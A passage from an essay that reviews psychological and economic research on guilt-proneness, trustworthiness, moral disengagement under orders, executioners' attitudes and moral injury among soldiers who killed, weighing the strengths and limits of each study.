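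The low and high groups are the bottom and top quarters of the participants, except in the sixth study, which recruited only people from the bottom and top thirds. The first study's figures come from the part of the GASP that measures thinking badly of one's own actions. The differences look large because the comparisons leave out everyone in the middle. Across all participants in the first four studies, the correlations between guilt-proneness and trustworthy choices ranged from about 0.14 to 0.23, so the trait accounted for 2 to 5 per cent of the variation in what people did.

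The same results show how much a client could infer from a stranger's true score, if the client somehow learned it. In the honesty study, about 29 per cent of those who told the truth scored in the top quarter, compared with 16 per cent of the liars, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Roughly 18 per cent of the honest and 35 per cent of the liars scored in the bottom quarter, a ratio of about 0.5. Without a score, the client should expect 72 per cent of strangers to tell the truth. A top-quarter score should raise that to 82 per cent, and a bottom-quarter score should lower it to 57 per cent. The first study yields almost the same ratios. These scores are useful evidence, but anyone who refused to deal with low scorers would turn away many honest people.

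Shame predicted trustworthy behaviour less well than guilt did. In the first study, the tendency to think badly of oneself was only weakly related to returning the money, and the relationship disappeared once Levine and colleagues controlled for guilt. In the fourth study, the correlation between shame-proneness and trustworthy behaviour was about 0.01. These results fit Sznycer's account of guilt and shame.

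Levine and colleagues also claim that guilt-proneness predicts trustworthiness better than the Big Five personality traits do, but its lead over agreeableness is narrow. In the honesty study, guilt-proneness correlated with telling the truth at 0.16 and agreeableness at 0.15, while the other four traits had almost no correlation. When the researchers analyzed all the traits together, guilt-proneness still predicted honesty and agreeableness fell just short of statistical significance. They also compared the traits in the second study, but they measured each of the Big Five with only two questions, which put those traits at a disadvantage.

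The sums of money were small, and in the first study a participant gained only $1.25 by cheating. Guilt that outweighs $1.25 might not outweigh a much larger gain, so the studies cannot show how much temptation a guilt-prone person will resist. Even for small sums, one decision may not reliably predict the next. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a 2019 review, found mixed evidence on whether behaviour in the trust game reflects a stable trait or a reaction to the situation.

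### Responsibility, permission and lying

According to commitment theory, a lawyer stays honest because she expects guilt to hurt. Levine and colleagues tested something close to this by asking participants how much they would be influenced by the guilt of keeping everything, and how responsible they felt for their partner. The sense of responsibility explained the link between guilt-proneness and trustworthy behaviour, and anticipated guilt added nothing to the explanation. This is a problem for the theory if it means that guilt-prone people behave reliably for some reason other than the pain they expect.

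The two measures are hard to separate. In the fourth study their correlation was 0.81, so people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. The responsibility questions included how morally obliged people felt to share the money, which comes close to asking whether they would share it. And a person with a strong enough aversion to cheating might never be tempted, and so never think about how guilty she would feel. I would not give up the commitment theory on this evidence alone, but the evidence doesn't support the simple view that people behave well to avoid the pain of guilt.

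In the fifth study, 402 participants learned that the first player had passed them either $2 or all of his $20. The amount then tripled. When he had passed all $20, participants returned about $3 more of the resulting $60 for each standard deviation of guilt-proneness. When he had passed only $2, guilt-prone participants returned no more than the others. Levine and colleagues conclude that guilt-prone people are more trustworthy but not more generous in general.

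*Empathy, Guilt Proneness, and Gender* associates guilt-proneness with helping, and cites an experiment in which guilt-prone people spent longer on a tedious task for a charity. This is compatible with the earlier findings if the charity's request created an expectation, as the $20 did. In that case, guilt-proneness mainly shows how someone will treat people who depend on him and expect something of him, which includes allies but not enemies.

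People can also be trusted to do wrong. Levine and colleagues define trustworthiness as the propensity to fulfil another person's positive expectations, and they note that a boss may trust an employee to keep misconduct secret. By this definition, an SS officer who reliably kept the murders secret was trustworthy to Himmler.

The sixth study comes closest to testing the effect of approval. Before playing, participants read either a code of conduct that stressed responsibility to others or instructions that encouraged them to look after themselves. Among the guilt-prone, 86 per cent returned the money after reading the code and 61 per cent after the selfish instructions. Among those low in guilt-proneness, the figures were 63 and 39 per cent. Both groups behaved worse when given permission to be selfish, but the gap between them was almost the same, at 23 percentage points after the code and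 22 after the selfish instructions.

The four-step argument holds that approval makes reliable and unreliable people look alike, but in this game they acted differently even with approval. However, the study measured conduct rather than guilt afterward, and selfishness over lottery tickets is very different from violence. The partner was also still relying on the participant, unlike an enemy in war.

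Guilt-prone people may also break rules to spare others. *The Functions of Guilt* (Ent and Baumeister, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants rolled a die in private to decide whether another person would watch videos or proofread a statistics book. Guilt-prone participants reported results that gave the other person the videos more often than chance would predict, so some of them had apparently lied to the experimenter. This is evidence that guilt-prone people avoid burdening others even when the rules allow it, but also that they follow rules less reliably than other people when doing so would burden someone.

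### Misconduct at work and reoffending

Games lack the stakes of ordinary life, but Taya Cohen, one of Levine's co-authors, had earlier studied guilt-proneness and conduct in business. According to *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression*, a 2013 review, she and her colleagues found that guilt-prone people were less likely to lie for money or in negotiations, to misbehave at work, or to make unethical business decisions such as exploiting a legal loophole. Because the law permits the use of a loophole, this last finding suggests that guilt-proneness can restrain people where no official rule does, although colleagues may still disapprove of a person who uses one.

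*Childhood Disorder*, a 2022 study of shame and guilt in children and adolescents, describes similar evidence on aggression. In earlier research on 1,099 children, adolescents and adults, those with higher guilt scores on versions of the TOSCA were less aggressive and handled anger more constructively. Shame-prone people tended to handle anger worse.

Such studies cannot show that guilt causes good conduct, because a stable home might produce both. An experiment that increased guilt-proneness and then followed people's behaviour would be better evidence. *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, found no experiments that targeted guilt or shame in young offenders. Programmes that targeted moral judgement improved it by about 0.39 of a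 standard deviation but had almost no effect on reoffending. Whether teaching offenders to feel guilt would do more to reduce reoffending is unknown.

The best evidence on serious wrongdoing comes from American jails. For *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), the psychologists June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez measured guilt-proneness in 476 inmates soon after they arrived. They followed the inmates for a year after release, interviewing 332 and obtaining arrest records for 446. Guilt-prone inmates were less likely to reoffend. Because the researchers measured guilt-proneness first, the later offences cannot have lowered the scores, but the inmates' earlier lives may have shaped both their guilt-proneness and their reoffending.

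Shame had two opposite effects on reoffending. Shame-prone inmates tended to blame other people for what they had done, and those who blamed others reoffended more. But among inmates who blamed others to the same degree, those more prone to shame reoffended less. A parole board assessing a miserable prisoner therefore needs to know what he is miserable about and whether he blames others.

Two earlier papers support parts of this result. *Assessing Jail Inmates' Proneness to Shame and Guilt* (Tangney, Stuewig and colleagues, 2011) tested a version of the TOSCA for offenders on 550 inmates held on felony charges. *Working at the social-clinical-community-criminology interface* (Tangney, Mashek and Stuewig, 2007) reported that guilt-proneness predicted reoffending after jail. But the papers share leading researchers and probably many inmates, so they are not an independent replication.

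All these findings are about a lasting tendency to feel guilt. A judge or a neighbour more often has to deal with guilt over one act, and there is less evidence about that. Ent and Baumeister describe a study in which people wrote about an occasion when they had felt guilty. Forty per cent said they had learned a lesson, and just over 20 per cent said they had changed their behaviour. Others may have changed without saying so, but remorse over one act looks like a weaker guarantee of reliable behaviour than the lasting tendency.

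### Guilt as the fear of letting someone down

Economists usually study guilt through choices and not through questionnaires. In *Guilt in Games* (2007), Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg proposed that guilt grows with how far a person disappoints someone else's expectations. In its simplest form, a person's utility, meaning how good she finds an outcome overall, is

*U* = *m* − *θ* × max(0, *E* − *x*)

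where *m* is what she earns, *x* is what her partner receives, *E* is what she thinks he expected to receive, and *θ* is how much each point of disappointment hurts her. The "max" means that she feels no guilt if he gets at least what he expected. Economists call this tendency guilt aversion.

Suppose the lawyer can earn 2 points by being honest or 3 by cheating, and her client gets 2 points if she is honest and nothing if she cheats. Let *θ*, her sensitivity to guilt, be 0.8. If she thinks he is certain of her honesty, he expects 2 points, so cheating is worth 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 to her and she stays honest. If she thinks he gives her only an even chance of being honest, he expects 1 point, so cheating is worth 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.2 and she cheats. Her reliability therefore depends on how much she thinks her client trusts her, and if she thinks he expects nothing, she has no reason to feel guilty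 about cheating him.

The theory offers an explanation of why promises work. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) recounts a 2006 finding by Gary Charness and Dufwenberg that a promise in a trust game can significantly affect behaviour even when nobody enforces it. Their explanation is that the promise raises the partner's expectations, so breaking it would cause more guilt. But the same paper cites a 2022 experiment in which promises made on request had no significant effect, and about 41 per cent of participants broke them.

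Participants who cooperated in Charness and Dufwenberg's game also tended to believe that their partners expected it. But the belief need not have caused the cooperation, because a cooperative person may assume that everyone expects cooperation. In 2010, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues asked first players what they expected and told second players the answers before the second players chose, and the relationship between expectations and behaviour almost vanished.

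Christoph Vanberg had raised a different objection in 2008. He let players exchange promises, then secretly gave some of them new partners who had received promises from someone else. The new partners expected just as much, but players were less inclined to honour another person's promise than their own. People seem to keep promises partly because they made them, and not only to avoid disappointing anyone. So a lawyer may keep a promise to her client even if she knows he doesn't fully believe it.

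Newer experiments still use Ellingsen's method of revealing expectations. In *Gender differences in guilt aversion in Korea and the United Kingdom*, the first player states how likely he thinks the second is to cooperate, and the second sees this figure before choosing. *Functional Connectivity Basis and Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms for Gender Differences* describes a version with 45 rounds, each with a different anonymous partner and no feedback. Repeated rounds let researchers see whether the same person cooperates more when a partner expects more. Averages can hide differences between people in this response. For instance, Gong, Brazil and colleagues (2019), in *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, linked psychopathic traits to weaker guilt aversion and less trustworthy choices.

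The researchers infer guilt in these games from how choices vary with expectations. A wish to be fair or to keep one's word could produce some of the same choices, so none of the games shows that anyone felt guilty.

### Whether observers can recognise guilt

Frank's sincere-manner pathway needs a visible sign of guilt, and two recent experiments looked for one.

In *Are there non-verbal signals of guilt?*, Julle-Danière, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020) had participants write about a time when they had felt guilty or proud, then save the text on a memory stick. To make those in the guilt group feel guilty, the experimenter told them that the stick was now corrupt and everyone's data was lost, and falsely implied that it was their fault. A hidden recording captured their reactions. Frowning and touching the neck were the movements most closely associated with guilt, both as participants reported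 it and as observers judged it, and nobody blushed.

These movements could easily have another cause. A person who hears that she has destroyed a research project may frown because she is confused or afraid of getting into trouble. The participants were all innocent, so the experiment also shows how innocent people may look when accused. A juror who took the same frown as a sign of guilt about a crime could be badly wrong.

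In *The nonverbal expression of guilt in healthy adults*, Stewart, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) studied guilt without an accuser. They showed people videos about matters such as wasted food, each after a remark like "You waste much more food than average". The remarks were the same for everyone. They filmed the participants and analysed the recordings of 77 people who reported guilt after at least one video. They found no distinctive guilty expression. People lowered their heads less often when they felt guilty than during any of the other emotions studied, and they slumped, nodded or touched their necks too rarely for the researchers to analyse these movements.

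The guilt was probably mild, since only 24 per cent of the videos meant to cause guilt produced it as the main emotion. Stewart and colleagues suggest that people may look guilty only when someone is watching. If so, the display is communication rather than an involuntary expression of feeling, which makes it less useful to Frank's theory. But an audience could still trigger a reaction that people cannot control, as it does with embarrassment, so the experiment does not rule out a sign of guilt that is hard to fake.

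Observers still act as if they can read remorse. Julle-Danière and colleagues note that judges and jurors claim to know when a defendant is sorry, and Stewart and colleagues cite research in which tears and a slumped posture made people seem more sincere. But people can fake both. In 2012 the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues filmed Canadian students describing wrongs they regretted and wrongs they pretended to regret. When pretending, the students showed a wider range of emotions, switched more abruptly between positive and negative ones, and hesitated more. However, the researchers found these differences by coding the films frame by frame, which a client or juror cannot do.

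A sacrifice may be easier to judge than a facial expression. Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe found in 2009 that people considered an apology more sincere when the offender had given something up to make it. The result held in imagined situations and in a laboratory game where a partner had treated participants unfairly. This supports the half of costly-signal theory that says people believe apologies involving a sacrifice, but it does not show that they are right to. In the apology game, a sacrifice separates honest players from fakers only if they expect many further dealings with each other, so an offender who expects to leave soon may make the sacrifice and cheat again.

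### Making amends at someone else's expense

A sincere and generous apology can still be unfair to someone outside the quarrel. Ilona de Hooge and colleagues reported in 2011 that guilty people gave more to the person they had wronged when they divided money among that person, themselves and someone uninvolved. They took the extra mainly from the uninvolved person's share and kept about as much for themselves as people who did not feel guilty. These experiments measured the effect of guilt after an act, and the victim did benefit, as they should.

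The usual experiment involves only two people, so the offender can't compensate the victim with a third person's money, and guilt looks like general kindness. In ordinary life other people are nearly always involved, and the offender may feel little guilt towards them. In one of the studies that Ent and Baumeister describe, only one of more than 100 accounts of guilt concerned a stranger, and 93 per cent concerned someone close. A sultan who felt he had wronged his troops might sincerely want to make it up to them, and compensate them with land he had taken from somebody else.

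## Why approved violence produces less guilt

People feel guilty mostly towards those close to them, and most approved violence is done to strangers and enemies, so distance alone could explain some of the calm that Alexander's commenters noticed. But executioners know exactly whom they are killing, and some of them report no sorrow either. Psychologists have offered several explanations of how permission or an order could reduce guilt. An observer needs to know which is right, because a man who is calm after a killing may believe he did nothing wrong, in which case his calm reveals the rule he lives by, or he may be good at excusing himself, which might make him dangerous even to his friends.

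### How approval can stop guilt

The simplest explanation is that the killer's rule against killing never covered the victim. Tooby and Cosmides, in *Groups in Mind*, observe that communities typically punish a killing within the group and praise an attack on its enemies. They explain the ban on murder as a kind of bargain, in which each person agrees not to kill his neighbours because he gains more from their agreeing not to kill him. A community has no such bargain with its enemies. Tooby and Cosmides also think people absorb the values of those around them, more deeply if others often watch them and could punish them severely. So a raider whose whole village approves of the raid has absorbed no value that condemns it.

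Someone ordered to kill may instead still believe the killing is wrong but hold whoever gave the order responsible. The social psychologists Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton studied this in *Crimes of Obedience* (1989). One of their main cases is the 1968 My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. They argued that once an authority has approved an act, people stop treating it as their own moral choice and see only a duty to obey. Routine then keeps their attention on the details of the job, and contempt for the victims weakens any remaining reluctance.

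*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, by the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999), treats obedience as one case of moral disengagement, his term for the ways people keep their moral standards from applying to harm they do. The paper lists eight of these ways. People can justify the act, give it a harmless name or compare it with something worse. They can hand responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group. They can also play down the injury, dehumanise the victims or blame them.

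Bandura thought the best functionaries feel bound by their duty to their superiors but not answerable for the harm they cause. Someone who felt responsible for nothing would work only while his superiors were watching. If Bandura is right, a person can feel no guilt over harm he was ordered to do and still be very reliable towards whoever gives the orders.

Obeying an order is sometimes less blameworthy than acting freely, and Tooby and Cosmides's theory of guilt can explain why. In one of their examples, an act takes 50 points of welfare from another person and gives the agent 1. Anyone who chooses it must value the other person's welfare at less than 1/50, or 0.02, of his own, and guilt follows if the other person deserved more. If the agent acts only to escape a punishment of 60 points, however, he might do so even if he valued the victim's welfare at nearly 60/50, or 1.2 times, his own.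 His obedience therefore shows no lack of care. This explanation applies only to orders backed by threats, because an agent who merely has permission can refuse without being punished.

The victim may also matter little to the killer. For Tooby and Cosmides, this could simply mean that the killer places little weight on an outsider's welfare, while Bandura emphasises that killers dehumanise or blame their victims. *What I don't know can hurt you*, a 2024 survey experiment, tested the effects of blame and nationality separately. Participants judged whether a pilot should bomb a building that contained an ISIS operative and a bystander. They found the bombing much more acceptable if the bystander was guilty than if he was innocent, and this difference accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in their answers. Whether he was local or foreign made no significant difference. The result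 supports Bandura's emphasis on blame, but participants were judging someone else's bombing, and a pilot might feel guilty about an attack that the public found acceptable.

Some killers may even think they would have done wrong by refusing. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence has a moral motive. The people who commit it believe they ought to hurt or kill to create, protect, end or honour a relationship, as when a family avenges a murdered son. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that a man will feel guilty if he spares someone he was supposed to kill in revenge.

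### Belief or excuse

The explanations differ on whether the killer still thinks that anyone did wrong, and on what could make him feel guilty later:

| Why he feels no guilt | Does he think anyone did wrong? | What could bring guilt |
|---|---|---|
| His rule does not cover this victim | No | Adopting a wider rule |
| Someone else gave the order | Possibly, but not himself | Realising that he could have refused |
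| The victim counts for little | Not seriously | Getting to know the victim or the family |
| Killing was his duty | No, unless he had refused | Losing faith in the cause |

Bandura's theory is hard to place in this table. He holds that soldiers keep the moral standards they had as civilians, and that armies redefine killing so that those standards no longer condemn it. But a soldier who sincerely accepts the new definition has no guilt to suppress. Fiske and Rai think this is the usual case, and they reject the assumption that people must set aside their morality to be violent.

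Bandura's evidence includes euphemisms for violence. Soldiers say "waste" instead of "kill", and dead civilians are called "collateral damage". Someone proud of a killing would seem not to need such words. Fiske and Rai could reply that speakers choose them to reassure outsiders. They could also point to warriors who take trophies from their enemies, which Tooby and Cosmides explain as a way to show off strength at home. These warriors are hardly trying to forget what they did, whereas Himmler's secrecy about the murder of the Jews is closer to what Bandura describes.

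The dispute matters because the reason a killer feels no guilt affects whether others can trust him. If he feels none because his rules permit killing enemies, his friends have some reason to expect he would still feel guilty about cheating them. But if he has talked himself out of guilt, he may be able to do the same after cheating them. Similarly, a lawyer who can persuade herself that one client deserved to be overcharged could overcharge any of the others and feel no guilt.

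Nobody can observe suppressed guilt directly, but someone suppressing it has reason to avoid learning about the victim, play down the injury and deny his own part in it. These habits should be most common among the people who do the killing. Guilt that appears only years later, as it does in some veterans, is weaker evidence of suppression, because they may not have believed until then that the killing was wrong.

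### Experiments with ordered shocks

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram ordered volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks that he described as dangerous, and 65 per cent obeyed. Bandura notes that Milgram told the volunteers he took full responsibility. The shocks were fake, and the obedience rate does not show how guilty the volunteers felt.

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have since run experiments with real, mildly painful shocks. They often measure the sense of agency, the feeling that one has caused an action oneself. People judge the delay between an action and its result to be shorter when they acted deliberately than when they moved involuntarily, so researchers can measure this feeling without asking about it. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2016 experiment in which volunteers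 pressed a key that sometimes shocked a partner, heard a tone and estimated the delay between the two. The average estimate was 367 milliseconds when they chose freely and 426 when they followed orders, which suggests that orders weaken the sense of agency.

The weaker sense of agency people have under orders is probably not an excuse in Bandura's sense, meaning a way to avoid guilt by disowning the act. *Only giving orders?*, a set of experiments from 2018, found that orders weakened the sense of agency whether or not a shock followed, and people have little reason to protect their consciences when their actions are harmless.

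Caspar's group studied guilt in a brain-imaging experiment on 40 people, mostly women, with an average age of about 25. Young (2020) describes the design in *When we follow orders to hurt someone, we feel their pain less*. Participants worked in pairs, and one lay in the scanner watching a live video of the other's hand. In 60 trials, the person in the scanner could decide whether to give the other a shock. In another 60, that person received orders, and half of the orders were to give a shock. Each shock earned the person giving it 5 cents.

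Participants gave an average of 23 shocks when they were free to decide and 30 under orders. They reported feeling less bad and less sorry about the ordered shocks, and PsyPost's *Brain imaging study reveals blunted empathic response to others' pain* (2021) adds that they felt less responsible for them. Patterns of brain activity that researchers associate with guilt and with seeing someone else in pain were also weaker under orders.

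The experimenters permitted the shocks in both conditions and paid for them, so both count as approved harm. The study compares ordering harm with permitting it. When participants were free to choose, they declined to give 37 of the 60 shocks on average, even though they lost a little money each time they refused. The rules did not require this restraint, so it counts against the idea that approval by itself removes every objection to hurting someone.

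Participants thought the ordered shocks looked weaker on the video, although the experimenters had told them that every shock was equally strong. Playing down the injury is one of Bandura's eight mechanisms, so this result favours suppression over the other possible explanation, that participants felt less guilt because they reasonably judged themselves less to blame. Hurting a stranger for 5 cents by choice is arguably worse than doing it on instruction, but an order doesn't change how much a shock hurts.

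The brain images cannot show whether participants felt less guilt or only shared less of the victim's pain, because weaker activity in some regions could mean either. *When the brain says "No!"*, a 2024 study of people who resisted immoral orders, lists several regions, such as the supramarginal gyrus, that earlier research had linked to both guilt and empathy.

In *Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure*, a 2021 experiment with simulated harm, one group followed orders and another chose freely. Participants who chose freely did harm in only 17 per cent of trials and watched in the rest. Those under orders took about 4 per cent longer to carry out a harmful order than a neutral one. Harmful acts also activated brain regions that researchers link to guilt. The small delay suggests that participants still saw something wrong in the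 act after an authority had ordered it.

Orders may weaken the sense of responsibility in the people who give them as well as in those who obey, so a chain of command may contain nobody who feels fully responsible for the harm. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, cite an earlier experiment in which commanders and the people who obeyed them both had a weaker sense of agency. In their own brain-imaging study, each participant decided in some trials whether another person should deliver a shock, and in others only passed on the experimenter's order. Activity linked to empathy was equally low in both roles, and lower than in people who had delivered shocks themselves in a previous study.

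However, the imaging results came from only 23 of the 40 participants. The researchers excluded 12 people for giving too few shocks to measure, so the results leave out many of those least willing to hurt anyone.

### Soldiers and officers

Obeying orders is part of a soldier's job, so soldiers might react differently from students. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues first compared 40 new officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 40 civilian students, all men, and could use the data from 77 of them. The civilians had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The cadets' estimates showed no reliable difference, because they judged the delay to be long even when they chose freely. The source of the orders, either a captain in uniform or a scientist in ordinary clothes, made no difference.

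A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates. Only the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. Their brains also responded strongly to the tone after each key press, with or without an order, while privates' brains responded weakly in both conditions. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training restores a sense of responsibility because it teaches people to answer for their own actions and those of their troops. But the senior cadets had master's degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate. More educated people tend to respond more strongly to such tones, so education could explain part of the difference in brain responses.

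These studies provide little evidence about guilt, but the privates' results make it harder to attribute a soldier's calm to the approval of what he did. For the privates, choosing freely felt much like obeying orders. If guilt followed the same pattern, a private might be just as detached from harm he chose to do himself, and his calm about an ordered killing would then reflect his years in the army more than the approval of that act.

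The researchers also followed up the junior cadets and found that those who stayed in the army had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. Staying is only a rough measure of reliability, but the finding is consistent with Bandura's view that the most dutiful people may feel least responsible for what they do.

Later brain-imaging work has found smaller differences between soldiers and civilians. According to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*, orders reduced activity linked to the sense of agency in both civilians and officer cadets, and the two groups did not differ significantly. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 study, gave cadets and civilians orders to shock someone and let them refuse. In both groups, seeing the victim receive a shock activated regions that researchers associate with empathy and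 guilt. The cadets had a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed. Military training may therefore affect soldiers' sense of agency without stopping them from responding to a victim's pain.

### Imagining a justified killing

Giving a mild shock to a fellow volunteer, who will soon have a turn at the controls, is very different from killing someone. Pascal Molenberghs and colleagues studied imagined killing in war in *The Neural Correlates of Justified and Unjustified Killing* (2015). Participants lay in a scanner and watched animated videos from a gunman's viewpoint, imagining that they were shooting either enemy soldiers or innocent civilians. The lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, was more active when they imagined shooting civilians, and this response was stronger in participants who felt guiltier about shooting them.

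This study supports the explanation that people feel less guilt about approved violence because they believe it is acceptable, rather than because they make excuses for it afterwards. The participants had killed nobody, so they had nothing to excuse, and they probably responded less to the soldiers' deaths because they thought it acceptable to shoot soldiers in a war. But the enemy soldiers in the videos were also more dangerous than the civilians, so the results also fit the prediction from Cimpeanu and colleagues' model that guilt depends on whether the victim was trying to do harm. A better test would keep the victim the same and change only what the gunman's superiors allowed.

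### Prison staff who carry out executions

Executioners kill with the approval of the law. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of staff at prisons in three Southern US states. Execution teams put prisoners to death, support teams comforted the condemned prisoners and the families of their victims, and the remaining guards took no part. La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables* reports 246 interviews and a questionnaire of 19 statements, including that murderers have lost the right to live and that executions now keep suffering to a minimum.

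Members of the execution teams gave the most moral, social and economic justifications for the death penalty. They were also the most likely to deny personal responsibility and to dehumanise the prisoners. Support teams rejected such views, and so did the uninvolved guards, though less firmly. This moral disengagement seems to depend on whether people took part in the killing. The Death Penalty Information Center's summary, that it rises with closeness to the execution, isn't quite right, because the support teams were closer to executions than the uninvolved guards.

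Suppression predicts this, because only the executioners have a killing to excuse. However, people who already believe in the death penalty may be more willing to join an execution team. *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, a later article by Bandura, reports that support staff became more morally disengaged as they took part in more executions, which selection alone cannot explain. But the support staff had also listened to families describe how the murderers had killed their relatives, which might have sincerely convinced them that the executions were just.

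A more basic weakness of the questionnaire is that Osofsky and colleagues count any agreement that murderers have lost the right to live as moral disengagement. Such agreement may be an excuse, but it may also be a considered moral view that many people who will never see an execution share. The scores therefore show that executioners justify the killing more than other staff do, but not whether they would feel guilty without the justification.

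The interviews in Bandura's article show more of what the staff felt, and their accounts differ. One man said, "According to the law this was justified. I never felt pain or sorrow." If he was telling the truth, his calm came from the law's approval. Another found the work harder when he got to know the prisoners, so he preferred not to know them, which suggests he was avoiding a feeling. A San Quentin guard who had strapped prisoners' legs to the chair in 126 executions insisted that he was not the executioner. His job made that excuse easy, because each member of a strap-down team secured a different part of the body.

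One man's first execution affected him deeply, but the next two or three did not. "It affected me that it didn't affect me," he said. He seems to have thought that a decent person would be troubled by even a lawful execution. Repetition had worn that feeling away, but he still felt that its absence was wrong.

Another executioner complained that public argument about the death penalty was more stressful than the executions. Tooby and Cosmides's theory can explain this, because someone whose conscience absorbs other people's values should become uneasy when those people disagree. Bandura's can too, since a justification is harder to believe when much of the country rejects it.

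Chiappetta and Johnson (2021), in *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, analysed three earlier works on execution teams and found that the procedures only partly protect staff from stress. That stress could come from disgust or fear as well as guilt. But staff have reasons to hide guilt from researchers, since admitting it could make it harder to keep working. The executioners in Bandura's article describe their work as a job like any other, yet La Nación includes a remark that team members never talk about it, even with their families or one another. Prison rules or fear of public hostility may explain some of the silence, but people who saw the work as ordinary would have less reason to hide it from their colleagues.

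## Guilt after approved violence, and what happens when approval ends

Few people ever carry out an execution, but armies have trained millions to kill with the approval of their governments, comrades and often their families. Some soldiers who killed within the rules later feel guilty about it, so approved violence can cause guilt. Clinicians who treat veterans consider this guilt part of a wider condition called moral injury.

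### Moral injury

Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent acts that violate one's moral beliefs. The first official definition of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) listed guilt about surviving, or about what a person had done to survive, as a symptom, largely because of experience with Vietnam veterans. Later research on PTSD concentrated on fear. *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) argued that this focus led clinicians to miss people who were distressed by something they had done.

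In the theory of Litz and colleagues, moral injury begins when someone realises, at the time or much later, that an act conflicts with his moral beliefs. The effect depends on how he explains the act to himself. If he blames the extraordinary demands of war, he can accept that he did wrong without concluding that he is a bad man. If he takes the act as proof that he is bad, he feels shame, expects others to condemn him and avoids them. He then misses the chance to be forgiven, and the longer he hides, the surer he becomes that nobody would forgive him. Litz and colleagues think guilt about the act itself does less damage, because it moves people to put things right.

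Moral injury doesn't always involve guilt. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* describes an older account by Shay, who introduced the concept and defined it as a betrayal of what is right by someone in legitimate authority. A soldier whose commander betrayed him may be angry and have nothing to feel guilty about. The paper also cites estimates that between 5 and 25 per cent of soldiers develop shame, guilt, anger or a sense of betrayal after deployment. These estimates combine people who blame themselves with people who blame their superiors.

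### Killing an armed enemy

Approval is clearest when a soldier kills an armed enemy in battle. Litz and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of American soldiers and Marines in which 32 per cent said they were directly responsible for the death of an enemy combatant.

Several studies have linked killing in combat to later PTSD symptoms. Rachel MacNair found in 2002 that Vietnam veterans who had killed but seen only light combat had more PTSD symptoms than those who had seen heavy combat and killed nobody. The psychologist Shira Maguen and her colleagues found that, among Vietnam veterans with similar exposure to combat, those who had killed had more PTSD symptoms, behaved more violently and found it harder to function in daily life. Among veterans of the Iraq War, killing predicted PTSD symptoms, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems.

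These studies measured illness, which could come from horror or grief as well as guilt. In a 1997 study by Kris Henning and Christopher Frueh, guilt about particular things veterans had done or failed to do in combat accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in how much they relived events and avoided reminders of them, but only 8 per cent of the variation in the overall severity of their PTSD. Once the researchers allowed for this guilt, neither the amount of combat nor a general tendency to feel guilty predicted symptoms. But illness may also make people feel guiltier about the past. And a veteran who says he has killed may be thinking of a death that nobody approved.

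The strongest evidence that approval protects soldiers comes from Norway. *Killing in Combat as a Potentially Morally Injurious Event* (Nordstrand, Noll and colleagues, 2025) compared 10,605 veterans of a peacekeeping mission in Lebanon from 1978 to 1998 with 4,053 veterans of a combat mission in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2011. Peacekeepers who had killed were more likely to have PTSD, depression, anxiety and insomnia. They also drank more and had a lower quality of life. Among the Afghanistan veterans, killing did not predict any of these problems, but being in danger and seeing people die or suffer injury did.

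Andreas Nordstrand, the psychologist who led the study, attributed the difference to group norms and the rules of the mission (*Soldiers can cope with killing*, Norwegian SciTech News, 2025). Soldiers in Afghanistan expected to fight aggressive opponents, and their comrades accepted that they might have to kill. The mission in Lebanon was to calm tensions and keep the peace. He added that killing is so remote from ordinary Norwegian life that soldiers take particular care to establish that they acted within their group's norms.

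If the peacekeepers' killings were also within their rules, permission alone did not protect them. The Norwegian results suggest that it matters whether a group expects violence or merely permits it. A soldier who joins a mission to fight has already accepted that he may kill, but a peacekeeper who has to shoot someone may feel that he or the mission has failed.

The comparison has weaknesses. The missions took place in different decades, so the groups differed in age, training and the time since they had served. Few in either group had killed anyone, so a modest effect would be easy to miss, although Nordstrand saw no trend towards one in Afghanistan. The researchers also measured health rather than guilt, and someone can sleep well and drink little while still believing he did something wrong.

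The American results are a more serious difficulty. Troops in Iraq were also on a combat mission, and their training and comrades also prepared them to kill, but those who killed were more likely to have problems later. One possible reason is that approval was less clear in Iraq, where fighters often looked like civilians. In the 2003 survey, 20 per cent of soldiers and Marines said they were responsible for the death of a non-combatant. If many of those who reported killing were unsure whom they had killed, the American and Norwegian results are compatible. Otherwise, the protection Nordstrand describes may depend on something particular to Norway's army or to how Norwegians treated returning veterans.

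### Killing civilians and taking part in abuse

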